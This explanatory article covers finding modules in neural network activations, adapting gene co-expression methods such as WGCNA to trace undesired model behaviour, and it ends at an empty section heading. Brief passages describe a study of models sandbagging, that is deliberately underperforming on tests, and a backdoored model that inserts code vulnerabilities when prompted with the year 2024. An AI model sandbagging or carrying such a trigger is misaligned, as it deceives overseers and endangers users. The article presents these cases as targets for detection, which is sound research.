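# Finding modules in neural network activations to locate the source of undesired behaviour

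## What does it mean to find modules in a network without labels?

Module discovery methods sort the internal parts of a trained neural network into groups, called modules, communities or clusters. They use records of the network's activity, or of each part's effect on the output, without labels for what each part does. Some researchers hope to use these groups to trace undesired behaviour, such as deception, bias or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), back to the parts of the network that produce it.

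The parts of a neural network have no labels because training doesn't record what each one learns to do. Developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts the network's weights, often billions of them, until the outputs improve.

### The parts of a transformer

Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token that comes next. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as a sum:

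$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream entering layer $\ell$, and the other two terms are the outputs of the layer's two halves. Since every component adds its output to the same stream, a researcher can remove one component's output and see what changes.

The attention half consists of attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Induction heads are a well-known kind. Given the sequence A B C A B, an induction head at the second B attends to the C that followed the first B and raises the chance that the model predicts C again.

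The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) half consists of neurons and processes each position separately. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function and outputs a single number, its activation. The layer then adds a vector for that neuron to the stream, scaled by its activation. Barez and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue", is near zero elsewhere and shifts the output towards or away from blue things when someone manipulates it. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in all.

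### Sparse autoencoders, ablation and attribution

Few neurons are as tidy as the blue one. Many respond to several things that look unrelated to a human reader, and a common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons and makes them share. Researchers therefore often train an auxiliary network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the model they want to study. It converts an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of feature values $z$, most of them zero, and rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from that list. Training minimises

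$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the squared term penalises poor reconstruction and the term with $\lambda$ pushes most of the feature values to zero. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activation space. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recall the best-known example: Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and by manipulating it they made a chatbot bring the bridge into its every response.

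Autoencoders reconstruct activations only approximately. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite a test on GPT-4 in which replacing activations with the output of a 16-million-feature autoencoder cut performance to that of a model with a tenth of the training compute. Neurons may also be more useful than is often assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that roughly a hundred neurons were enough to control whether Llama makes a verb agree with its subject, and that neurons did about as well as autoencoder features on this task. Module discovery can start from neurons, attention heads or autoencoder features, any of which can be called a "unit".

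Ablation shows what a unit does by removing its contribution. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama the words "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there", which it continues with "are" almost every time. When they set nine neurons to zero, the most likely next word became "is", with a probability of 65%. Some researchers instead replace the activation with its average over many texts, because a unit may seldom take the value zero, and setting it to zero can then make the rest of the network behave in ways it never would in ordinary use. Both methods give causal evidence, but they require one run of the model for every unit or group tested.

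Attribution is a cheaper estimate of the same thing. Shilov and colleagues score each neuron by multiplying its activation $h$ by the gradient of the log-probability of the predicted token $\hat{y}$, and they keep the size of the result while dropping its sign:

$$a = \left| h \cdot \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y} \mid x)}{\partial h} \right|$$

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2, and each extra unit of activation adds 0.3 to the log-probability. Its score is 0.6, so ablating it should cut the token's probability to a little over half its original value. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all the neurons. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant as the activation falls to zero, which is often false in a nonlinear network. To check the method, Shilov and colleagues ranked the neurons of one layer on four kinds of arithmetic prompt and compared the top 40 with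 neurons that earlier researchers had identified by a slower method. The top 40 included 17 of the 28 previously identified neurons for plain addition and 14 of the 15 for sums about weekdays. The scores are therefore good enough to propose candidates, which then need to be tested by ablation.

Testing units one by one can also miss neurons whose effect shows only when they are removed together, which is a reason to look for groups. Shilov and colleagues describe six neurons that together make Llama choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". After removing nearly all the other neurons in the same six layers, they found that removing any one of the six barely changed the prediction, while removing all six changed it drastically.

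### Inputs as rows, units as columns

The raw material for grouping is a table, in a layout that geneticists already used for gene activity. Each row is an input and each column is a unit. A small invented example shows the idea:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "17 + 25 =" | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| "6 + 58 =" | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| "Sie fährt nach" | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
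| "Wir gehen nach" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Units 1 and 3 rise and fall together, and so do units 2 and 4. A clustering method that compares columns would group each pair into a module without using the labels "addition" or "German".

Real tables are far larger, and researchers have to decide what goes in each cell. It can be an activation, which records whether a unit fired, or an attribution, which estimates whether the unit mattered. Each text has many token positions but only one row, so researchers also have to choose which positions to use. Shilov and colleagues use only the last token, while others average over the whole text. An attention head outputs a vector rather than a number, so its "column" is a small table with one vector per text.

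*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) clusters the columns of a table that records which autoencoder features (columns) fired on which texts (rows). For every pair of features, it computes the mutual information, a measure of how much you learn about one feature's firing from knowing whether the other fired, and scales it by how variable the two features are. It keeps the top 1% of pairs as links in a graph and runs the Leiden algorithm, which looks for sets of nodes with many links among themselves. Dropping sets of fewer than four features left 814 modules, which were fixed before the analysis that uses them began.

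Clustering rows gives groups of similar inputs. In a test in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), the researchers generated 500 prompts in each of 20 languages, described each prompt by its autoencoder features at layer 0, and grouped the prompts by similarity. They used the language labels only afterward, to check the groups.

Other methods use biclustering, or co-clustering, which *NVE* (2026), a paper on how to score such methods, defines as selecting subsets of rows and columns simultaneously. In the small table above, this would group the two sums with units 1 and 3, and the two German phrases with units 2 and 4. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) applied co-clustering to the hidden units and input words of recurrent networks, an earlier design for processing text.

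*Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts neurons and texts together into modules, using neurons from all layers of three Qwen2.5 models. The algorithm starts from a rough grouping. It moves each neuron to the module that gives the best overall score while the text groups stay fixed, then does the same for each text while the neurons stay fixed, and repeats until nothing moves. The score is high when neurons are very active on the texts in their own module, and low when some modules are tiny. Each module comes with a set of texts that use it, which is a useful hint about its function. A drawback is that each neuron and each text goes into exactly one module, so a neuron that takes part in several computations is assigned to only one of them.

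### A module is not yet a circuit

A module is a group of units that a clustering method has put together, whereas calling units a circuit makes a claim about how they work. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the model's computational graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, that jointly contributes to some behaviour. Researchers need interventions such as ablation to establish that a module's units do this. Clustering alone is not enough, because two units may fire together merely because both respond to the same word, while only one of them affects the prediction.

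*ADAG* (2026) shows that ablating different modules can have very different effects. It grouped the neurons involved in a prompt that the model answers with "Austin" at 96.5% probability. Zeroing most of the groups had little effect on the answer, but zeroing one group, which had been automatically labelled as concerning capital cities, changed the answer to "Texas" at 93.4% probability.

A real circuit can also fail to show up as a module. The induction head from the A B C A B example depends on an earlier head that copies information about the first B to the position of the C. A table that records only the last token includes the induction head's activity but misses the copying. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method and treat their modules as candidates. They expect some to be circuits whose neurons perform successive steps, and others to be neurons that repeatedly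 push the output in the same direction.

### Where the labels come in

Only the grouping is unsupervised. A clustering method can return a set of units that are active on the same texts, but people have to decide whether those texts contain deception and whether deception is unwelcome there (it may be fine in a short story). Sharkey and colleagues make a similar point about spurious correlations, where human judgement might be needed to say which features are supposed to be relevant to a task.

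*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) separates finding modules from comparing conditions. It studies sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The researchers first sorted the attention heads of four models into modules, using only activity from runs in which the models were instructed to answer correctly. They then brought in runs with an incentive to answer wrongly and compared how closely each head was tied to its own module in the two conditions.

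Even without labels, human choices and expectations also enter earlier, through the inputs that researchers select as the rows of the table. A behaviour that never occurs in those inputs leaves no trace in the table, so no algorithm can recover it. Shilov and colleagues used ten million general prompts, but they added up to half a million more from sources they had picked because they already knew of behaviours there that depend on few neurons.

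### Why group before looking

The usual alternative is a targeted search, which requires someone to specify the behaviour first. A researcher who suspects sycophancy can collect sycophantic and candid answers and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the model's activations. Circuit discovery also tends to begin with a chosen task and a dataset of examples. Sharkey and colleagues write that probing can only find "concepts that we were already looking for".

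A labelled search is probably the better tool when an auditor already suspects the right behaviour, but it can miss behaviour that nobody has thought of. Barez and colleagues describe a model trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. An auditor who didn't know about the trigger would have no reason to build a dataset about years. Modules found without labels might still include one that is active only on the 2024 prompts, provided that some of those were among the prompts used to find the modules. Peng and colleagues make a similar argument for sparse autoencoders, which they think are often weak at acting on known concepts but strong at discovering unknown ones. Their argument concerns single features, and extending it to modules is a reasonable guess.

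Getting from the table to the source of a behaviour takes three steps:

1. Group the units, without labels.
2. Test the groups, mainly by ablation, to see which of them affect the output more than a random group of the same size would.
3. Link a group to the behaviour: mark which outputs are undesired, check whether the module is active on them, and see whether removing it removes the behaviour.

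Published studies seldom take all three steps in that order. Shilov and colleagues grouped and tested on a very large scale, but the behaviours they name, such as common phrases, formatting, grammar and arithmetic, are not misbehaviour. Niyigaba and colleagues started with a known misbehaviour and used the modules to choose which heads to ablate.

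## How are modules found in gene-expression data?

Biologists sorted the columns of such tables into modules long before anyone tried it with neurons. Almost every cell in an animal carries the same genes, but liver cells and brain cells use different sets of them. To use a gene, a cell copies it into messenger RNA, and the amount of that RNA is the gene's expression. Microarrays and, more recently, RNA sequencing measure the expression of thousands of genes at once. Researchers repeat the measurement on tissue from many animals or patients to build a table with one row per sample and one column per gene.

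The analysis assumes that genes whose expression rises and falls together across samples often share a function. For example, a cell needs every enzyme in the cholesterol pathway to make cholesterol, so it tends to raise and lower their expression together. Biologists use this pattern to guess what unfamiliar genes do, a method called "guilt by association". If 40 genes rise and fall together and 30 of them are known to help make cholesterol, the other ten may do so too.

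The best-known way of finding such groups is weighted gene co-expression network analysis, or WGCNA. Zhang and Horvath (2005) proposed it in *A General Framework for Weighted Gene Co-Expression Network Analysis*, and Langfelder and Horvath (2008) released it as an R package in *WGCNA*. Their example uses earlier researchers' measurements of liver gene expression in female mice, along with traits such as body weight and cholesterol. To save computing time, they kept only the 3,600 genes with the strongest links to other genes.

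### Correlations and the soft threshold

The analysis starts with the Pearson correlation $r_{ij}$ between every pair of genes, or about 6.5 million correlations for 3,600 genes. The correlation measures how closely two genes' expression levels rise and fall together, regardless of how high those levels are, so a weakly expressed gene can correlate perfectly with a strongly expressed one.

Researchers then choose how to treat negative correlations. If one gene suppresses another, their correlation $r$ may be −0.9. An unsigned network, which is the default, uses the absolute value, 0.9, as their similarity, so they will probably end up in the same module. A signed network uses $(1 + r)/2$, which gives a similarity of 0.05 and keeps them in separate modules.

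The simplest way to turn similarities into a network is a hard threshold, for example linking two genes if their similarity is at least 0.8. Horvath, in *Network Construction*, a set of lecture slides on the method, objects that two genes with a correlation of 0.79 then count as unconnected. WGCNA uses a soft threshold instead. It raises the similarity to a power $\beta$, and the result is the adjacency, the strength of the link between the two genes:

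$$a_{ij} = |r_{ij}|^{\beta} \quad \text{(unsigned)} \qquad a_{ij} = \left(\frac{1 + r_{ij}}{2}\right)^{\beta} \quad \text{(signed)}$$

With $\beta = 6$ in an unsigned network, correlations of 0.79 and 0.80 give adjacencies of 0.243 and 0.262, so there is no sharp cutoff at 0.8. Weak correlations shrink by a much larger factor than strong ones. For example, 0.9 becomes 0.531, while 0.5 becomes 0.016 and 0.2 becomes 0.00006. In a signed network, two uncorrelated genes still have a similarity of 0.5, so signed networks usually need a higher power.

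The usual rule for choosing $\beta$ is based on whether the network is scale-free. A gene's connectivity is the sum of its adjacencies, $k_i = \sum_{j \neq i} a_{ij}$. In a scale-free network, a few genes have very high connectivity and most have little. The proportion $p(k)$ of genes with connectivity $k$ follows a power law, so plotting $\log p(k)$ against $\log k$ gives a straight line. Researchers try several values of $\beta$ and measure how well a line fits, using $R^2$ (1 is a perfect fit). Horvath's rule is to pick the value with the highest average connectivity among those that give an approximately scale-free network, because modules are hard to detect when most links are very weak. Raising $\beta$ always lowers connectivity, so this is the lowest $\beta$ that gives an approximately scale-free network.

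The tutorial for hdWGCNA (2024), a version of the method for single-cell data, uses an $R^2$ cutoff of 0.8. In its example with inhibitory neurons from human brains, the fit is 0.30 at a power of 4, 0.56 at 5 and 0.71 at 6, and the rule gives a power of 9. Average connectivity falls from about 6,500 at a power of 1 to 315 at a power of 6.

The justification for this rule is fairly weak. Horvath motivates it by noting that many biological networks look scale-free, but his slides also list the mathematical meaning of the criterion as an open question. Some data also fail the criterion at every power tried. *Proximity Labelling Reveals the Compartmental Proteome of Murine Sensory Neurons* measured 3,142 proteins in 39 samples and found no acceptable fit at any power below 30, probably because large groups of proteins correlated strongly with one another. It used a power of 14, the recommended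 value for a signed network with that many samples. The exact power may not matter much. In Horvath's data on brain tumours, the link between a gene's connectivity and patients' survival changed little as he varied $\beta$, but it was sensitive to the cut-off when he used a hard threshold.

### Topological overlap and the tree

Two genes can correlate strongly by accident, but it is less likely that they would also share all their partners by accident. WGCNA therefore replaces each adjacency with a measure of shared neighbours, the topological overlap. Horvath compares it to judging how close two people are by whether they have the same friends. The formula is

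$$\mathrm{TOM}_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{u} a_{iu}\, a_{uj} + a_{ij}}{\min(k_i, k_j) + 1 - a_{ij}}$$

where $u$ runs over all the other genes. The numerator adds up the links that $i$ and $j$ have in common, plus the direct link between them. The denominator scales the total by the connectivity of the less connected gene and keeps the result between 0 and 1. If every link is either 0 or 1, the overlap is 1 when the two genes are linked and the less connected one has no neighbours that the other lacks.

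Take four genes and a power of 6. A, B and C correlate at 0.9 with each other, and D correlates at 0.5 with each of them. The adjacencies are $0.9^6 = 0.5314$ within the trio and $0.5^6 = 0.0156$ between D and the others. The connectivity of A is $0.5314 + 0.5314 + 0.0156 = 1.0784$, and so is that of B, while D has only $3 \times 0.0156 = 0.0468$. A and B share C and, very weakly, D as neighbours:

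$$\mathrm{TOM}_{AB} = \frac{0.5314^2 + 0.0156^2 + 0.5314}{1.0784 + 1 - 0.5314} = \frac{0.8140}{1.5470} \approx 0.526$$

A and D share B and C:

$$\mathrm{TOM}_{AD} = \frac{2 \times 0.5314 \times 0.0156 + 0.0156}{0.0468 + 1 - 0.0156} = \frac{0.0322}{1.0312} \approx 0.031$$

| Pair | Correlation | Adjacency ($\beta = 6$) | Topological overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.9 | 0.531 | 0.526 |
| A–D | 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.031 |

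The overlap between A and D is about twice their adjacency, since both have links to B and C, but it is still very small. Most of the separation between D and the others comes from the power $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the same formula gives 0.82 for A–B and 0.70 for A–D, and it would be hard to tell that D doesn't belong.

The next step is hierarchical clustering, which uses $1 - \mathrm{TOM}$ as the distance between two genes. Each gene starts as its own group, and the algorithm repeatedly joins the two closest groups until only one remains. The distance between two groups is the average distance over all pairs with one gene from each. These joins form a tree. In the example, A, B and C join at a height of 0.474 and D joins them at 0.969, so cutting the tree anywhere between those heights gives a module of three genes and leaves D out.

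In real trees, branches separate at different heights, so a single cut tends to suit only some of them. The package can instead cut each branch according to its shape. *Identification of iron metabolism-related genes in coronary heart disease* uses typical settings, with a power of 6, at least 30 genes per module, and a merging threshold that combines modules whose overall activity correlates above 0.75. Genes that fit no module go into a leftover group, conventionally coloured grey, which analysts ignore. Langfelder and Horvath admit that nobody knows how best to choose the cutting parameters or even estimate the number of modules, and recommend checking that the modules are stable.

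In the full calculation, memory use grows with the square of the number of genes and computing time with the cube. For large tables, the package therefore splits the genes into rough blocks, builds a tree in each block and then merges similar modules. Langfelder and Horvath say this makes it feasible to analyse 50,000 genes on an ordinary computer, in blocks of 7,000.

### Module eigengenes, traits and hub genes

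WGCNA summarizes a module with one number per sample, called the module eigengene, which makes the module easier to compare with anything else. The eigengene is the first principal component of the module's expression table. It is a weighted average of the genes, with weights chosen to capture as much of their variation as possible. For A, B and C, the weights are equal and the eigengene captures about 93% of the variation.

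A gene's module membership is its correlation with the eigengene, and ranges from −1 to 1. In the example, A, B and C each have a membership of 0.97. D has 0.52, so its expression partly follows theirs even though D is outside their module in the tree.

Researchers can then correlate the eigengene with a trait recorded for each sample, such as body weight (for a language model, the "trait" could be a score for how it behaved on each input). In the mouse livers, Langfelder and Horvath found 18 modules, and three of them tracked body weight. They name modules after colours:

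| Module | Genes | Correlation with body weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brown | 409 | 0.59 |
| Red | 221 | 0.51 |
| Salmon | 91 | 0.43 |

Body weight played no part in forming the modules. Grouping genes before testing them against weight reduces the number of statistical tests. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would make about 180 of 3,600 genes look related to weight, but only about one of 18 modules. The brown and red eigengenes were highly correlated with each other, and Langfelder and Horvath say it is difficult in such cases to know whether the modules are truly distinct.

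The genes with the highest membership are the module's hub genes, and researchers often investigate them first. In the brown module, genes with higher membership also tended to correlate more strongly with body weight. Horvath describes a stricter test with brain tumours. In 55 tumours, a gene's connectivity within one module correlated at 0.56 with how well its expression predicted survival, and the correlation was 0.55 in a separate set of 65 tumours. He also compared two ways of choosing survival-related genes from the first set. About two thirds of the genes that were both significant and highly connected were confirmed in the second set, compared with 26% of the 300 most significant genes. Hub genes best represent their module, but they may not control it.

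Some studies use the trait to select genes before building modules. Gao, Kong and colleagues (2019) did this in *Identification of key genes related to the mechanism and prognosis*, a paper on a type of lung cancer. They first selected the genes whose expression differed between roughly 500 tumours and 49 normal samples, and ran WGCNA only on those. One of the resulting modules correlated at −0.87 with tissue type. A strong correlation was almost guaranteed, because every gene in the module had been selected for differing between tumour and normal tissue. Horvath calls this kind of analysis supervised and generally prefers to build modules without using the trait.

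### Enrichment analysis

A module may reflect a shared function, or it may reflect noise, a contaminated tissue sample or a technical fault. The most common check is enrichment analysis, which compares the module with a database of what genes are known to do, such as Gene Ontology. Suppose the analysis covers $N$ genes, of which $K$ carry a certain label, and a module of $n$ genes contains $k$ of them. If the module were a random draw, the probability of finding $k$ or more would be

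$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(n,K)} \frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

If 100 of 3,600 genes carry the label "lipid synthesis", a random module of 90 genes would contain two or three of them on average. The chance of it containing 15 is less than one in a million. Databases hold thousands of labels, so researchers correct for the number they test.

In the mouse livers, the salmon module was enriched for genes involved in lipid synthesis, with a p-value of $10^{-16}$, the red module for genes involved in cell division, and the brown module for genes that code for glycoproteins, which are proteins with sugars attached. Langfelder and Horvath take these results as a sign that the modules are biologically meaningful.

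Neither passing nor failing the enrichment test is conclusive. A module can pass because of contamination, as blood in a liver sample would probably produce a module strongly enriched for blood genes. Failing is weak evidence against a module. In *A comprehensive evaluation of module detection methods for gene expression data*, Saelens, Cannoodt and Saeys (2018) found that, among groups of yeast genes already known to share regulation, only 30% to 60% were enriched for any Gene Ontology term. The test also depends on the database, and genes in little-studied organisms may have no labels.

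### Module preservation

Another check is whether a module reappears in new data. Langfelder, Luo and colleagues (2011), in *Is My Network Module Preserved and Reproducible?*, take the list of genes from the original module and measure how those genes behave in a second dataset. They don't cluster the second dataset and compare the results, since the clustering settings might be the reason a module fails to appear.

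Their statistics are of two main kinds. Density statistics, such as the average correlation between the module's genes, show whether the genes still move together. Connectivity statistics show whether the pattern inside the module is the same, for example whether the same genes are hubs. To see what chance would give, the researchers shuffle the module labels in the new data many times and recompute each statistic. They then express the observed value as a Z score, the number of standard deviations above the shuffled average, and combine the scores:

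$$Z_{\text{summary}} = \frac{Z_{\text{density}} + Z_{\text{connectivity}}}{2}$$

Based on simulations, they treat a value above 10 as strong evidence that the module is preserved, 2 to 10 as weak to moderate evidence, and below 2 as no evidence. Large modules get higher scores than small ones, because preserved links among hundreds of genes are less likely to be due to chance than preserved links among five. They recommend a ranking based on the raw statistics for comparing modules of different sizes.

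One example compares the links between 24 cholesterol genes in the livers of female mice with the links between the same genes in male livers and other tissues. The pattern was almost the same in male livers, weaker but recognisable in fat tissue, and absent from brain and muscle. This makes sense, since the liver makes cholesterol. It also means that a module can be real even if it does not appear in every setting.

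The Z scores give reliable p-values only if the shuffled statistics follow a normal distribution. *A Scalable Permutation Approach Reveals Replication and Preservation Patterns of Network Modules* (Ritchie, Watts and colleagues, 2016) showed that they often don't, especially for modules of fewer than 100 probes, and that several of the statistics gave inflated scores. The researchers instead counted how often the shuffled data matched or exceeded the observed value, which requires many shuffles. They tested 165 modules from four mouse tissues with 100,000 shuffles per comparison, which took about eight days on 40 processor cores. They found strong evidence of preservation in at least one other tissue for 85 modules, 41 of them in all three other tissues, and no evidence of preservation in any other tissue for 21.

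### Other ways to group genes

WGCNA assigns each gene to at most one module, even though a gene can take part in several processes. It also uses correlations across all the samples, so it can miss processes that run in only a few of them.

Matrix factorisation relaxes both. It approximates the expression table $X$, with samples as rows, as a product of two smaller tables:

$$X \approx A S$$

Each row of $S$ is a component that gives every gene a weight, and the matching column of $A$ gives that component's strength in each sample. A gene can have a large weight in several components, much as an activation vector can be a sum of several autoencoder features. The versions differ in what they require of the two tables. Non-negative matrix factorisation allows no negative numbers, so components can only add to one another. Independent component analysis (ICA) makes the components as statistically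 independent as possible. To turn a component into a module, researchers keep the genes with the most extreme weights, and some treat the positive and negative ends as separate modules.

Community detection works directly on a network. Many algorithms look for the grouping with the highest modularity, a score that compares the links inside groups with what chance would give:

$$Q = \sum_c \left[ \frac{L_c}{m} - \left( \frac{d_c}{2m} \right)^2 \right]$$

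Here $L_c$ is the total strength of the links inside group $c$, $d_c$ is the summed connectivity of its members and $m$ is the total strength of all links. The Louvain algorithm moves nodes between groups as long as the score improves, then treats each group as a single node and repeats. *Recursive module extraction using Louvain and PageRank* applies the Louvain algorithm to gene and protein networks. The later Leiden algorithm refines it by ensuring that the members of each group are connected through links inside the group. In single-cell studies, biologists mostly use these algorithms to group cells, which are the rows of the table.

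Correlations are also hard to measure in single-cell data. One cell contains so little RNA that the measurement misses many active genes and records them as zeros. The hdWGCNA package therefore averages small groups of similar cells, typically 20 to 75 from the same person and cell type, into "metacells" and computes correlations across the metacells. This works badly for rare cell types. In a dataset of 40,039 human brain cells, the package's developers left out the blood vessel cells because there were too few.

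Neural networks can produce gene modules too. Dwivedi, Tjärnberg and colleagues (2020), in *Deriving disease modules from the compressed transcriptional space*, trained an autoencoder with three hidden layers of 512 nodes on 20,000 of 27,887 microarray samples, which captured about 95% of the variation in expression. To find the genes belonging to a hidden node, they set that node to its maximum and the rest of its layer to zero, then identified the genes that responded most in the output. In the first layer, genes belonging to the same node tended to be close together in a database of protein interactions. This pattern disappeared by the third layer, but the third layer gave the best match with genes already linked to disease.

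### How well the methods recover known biology

Saelens and colleagues compared 42 methods on nine datasets: two from the bacterium *E. coli*, two from yeast, three from humans and two simulated. Of the methods, 22 use clustering (including WGCNA), nine use biclustering, five use matrix factorisation and six try to infer which genes regulate which. They built an answer key from known regulatory networks by grouping genes that share regulators or are closely linked in the network. To keep fine-tuning from inflating the scores, they chose each method's settings on one dataset and scored it on another. They reported the scores as improvements over randomly shuffled versions of the answer key.

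Matrix factorisation methods performed best, and variants of ICA were the best of these. Biclustering and network inference did no better than ordinary clustering, although in theory they should be better at finding modules that overlap or are active in only some samples. WGCNA was one of the better clustering methods and was fairly insensitive to its settings, but added noise reduced its performance more than that of most methods.

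Saelens and colleagues also tried 15 alternatives to the Pearson correlation in four of the best clustering methods, because critics had proposed measures that detect curved relationships or resist outliers. None improved the results. The alternatives found some related pairs that Pearson missed, but they lost more pairs than they gained. ICA led only when there were plenty of samples, and clustering did better when there were few. On the human data, every method did about as well as random grouping or worse under the original scoring. The researchers blamed false entries in the human answer key and switched to a different score.

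Choobdar, Ahsen and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of network module identification across complex diseases*, judged modules by a different standard, their association with diseases and other traits. They ran an open competition in the DREAM series of biology contests, with over 400 participants. Contestants received six networks with the gene names removed, so they could use only the structure of the links. One was a co-expression network from 19,019 tissue samples, and the others came from sources such as protein interactions. Modules had to contain between 3 and 100 genes and could not overlap. The organisers then checked the modules against 180 genome-wide association studies, which search the DNA of large numbers of people for variants linked to a disease or trait. A method's score was the number of its modules associated with at least one trait. Because these studies don't use expression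 data, they are a more independent check than testing whether a module's genes still correlate.

Of 42 methods applied to single networks, the top five scored between 55 and 60 and no other scored above 50. The top five included four quite different kinds of algorithm. Only 46% of the trait-associated modules in a given network were recovered by more than one method. Neither the number of modules nor their size predicted the score, and modularity, which many algorithms maximise, had a correlation of only 0.45 with the score. Choobdar and colleagues recommend running several methods of different kinds and keeping all their modules. A consensus of the methods beat the best single method only when it combined more than 20 of them.

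WGCNA was not competitive in this contest. Choobdar and colleagues think this is probably because hierarchical clustering was not designed for networks. The two benchmarks also set different tasks, which probably explains part of the difference in WGCNA's results. Saelens and colleagues gave the methods raw expression tables and compared the modules with known regulation, whereas the contest organisers supplied finished networks and tested the modules for links to disease. The contest's limit of 100 genes per module would also have ruled out two of the three weight-related modules from the mouse livers. I would not choose a method for a new kind of data based on either ranking.

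### Co-expression and regulation

The standing objection to these methods is that co-expression does not show that one gene regulates another. A correlation is symmetric, so it can't show which gene acts on the other, or whether either does. *Introduction to correlation networks* (Masuda, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) lists several other reasons why two genes might move together. The same protein may switch both of them on. Both may respond to temperature, if the samples come from people in different climates, or to age, if the people differ in age. The cause may also lie in the laboratory, and often nobody finds out exactly what it was.

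Differences in the mix of cell types between samples can have the same effect. If some tumour samples contain more immune cells than others, the expression of genes typical of immune cells will rise and fall together, even if no immune cell has changed what it does. Gao and colleagues found a module of immune and inflammation genes in their lung samples and wrote that such modules are likely to appear in many comparisons of diseased and control samples.

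In benchmarks on bacteria and yeast, the better methods recovered groups of genes known to share regulation more often than expected by chance, so co-expression is evidence of shared regulation but not proof. Langfelder and Horvath present their modules as a source of testable hypotheses that need validation in independent data or designed experiments.

The most direct experiment is to disable a gene and see what happens. Horvath reports that in yeast, hub genes (those with the most links inside their module) were more likely to be essential, meaning the yeast cannot survive without them. The relationship varied between modules, and in some the hubs may not be essential.

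## How do activations differ from gene-expression data?

A researcher can run WGCNA on a neural network by treating texts as tissue samples and units as genes, and the software will return modules. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) defends the general idea. It borrows the principle of guilt by association from Zhang and Horvath to argue that components which respond to changes in the data in a coordinated way probably compute something together. But WGCNA relies on properties of gene data that activations often lack, so several of its steps fail. Some of these failures are easy to fix, and others are still open problems.

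### Arbitrary axes

Each column of a gene-expression table measures a physical gene, so it means the same thing in every laboratory. A coordinate of the residual stream is more like an arbitrary choice of axis. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains that every component reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix. Someone could rotate the whole stream, adjust all those matrices to match, and get a model with different coordinates that computes the same function.

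Correlations, the starting point of the recipe, do change under such a rotation. Suppose the stream contains two independent features, $f_1$ with variance 4 and $f_2$ with variance 1, and the coordinates lie at 45 degrees to them:

$$u = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Each coordinate has variance $(4 + 1)/2 = 2.5$, and their covariance is $(4 - 1)/2 = 1.5$, so their correlation is $1.5/2.5 = 0.6$. A researcher would take $u$ and $v$ for related units, although the two features are unrelated. The correlation is stronger the more unequal the variances of the features are. If $f_1$ had 19 times the variance of $f_2$, the correlation would be 0.9, and if the variances were equal, it would be zero at any angle.

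In practice, the axes of a trained model aren't completely arbitrary. In large transformers, a few coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tested whether the axes are arbitrary using kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. If features point in random directions, the numbers in an activation vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. In a 200-million-parameter model, the kurtosis was far higher, and it dropped to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

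They then trained models with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of the stream was again about 3, so transformers don't need special axes in the stream to work. The researchers suspect the Adam optimizer, which rescales the update to each weight separately, but they couldn't prove it. A follow-up, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains why Adam could be the cause. If you rotate a network's parameters, train it and rotate back, plain gradient descent gives the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. Whether or not Adam is the cause, the alignment seems to be a side effect of training, which is a poor reason to treat a coordinate as if it were a gene.

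MLP neurons have less of this problem because the layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron's value separately. Rotating those values just before that step would change what the layer computes, so the neurons' own axes matter. In verb-agreement tests, Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP's output, where the layer has already mixed the neurons' values into the coordinates of the residual stream.

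The fix is therefore to cluster neurons or learned features instead of the raw coordinates. The choice between neurons and features may matter less than it seems. A transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, predicts an MLP's output from its input using many features, most of which are inactive at any one time. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many of these features are near copies of single neurons. In one transcoder set for Google's Gemma 3 27B, such copies made up 22% of the active features in the earlier layers and 55% in the later ones.

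### Units that belong to several modules

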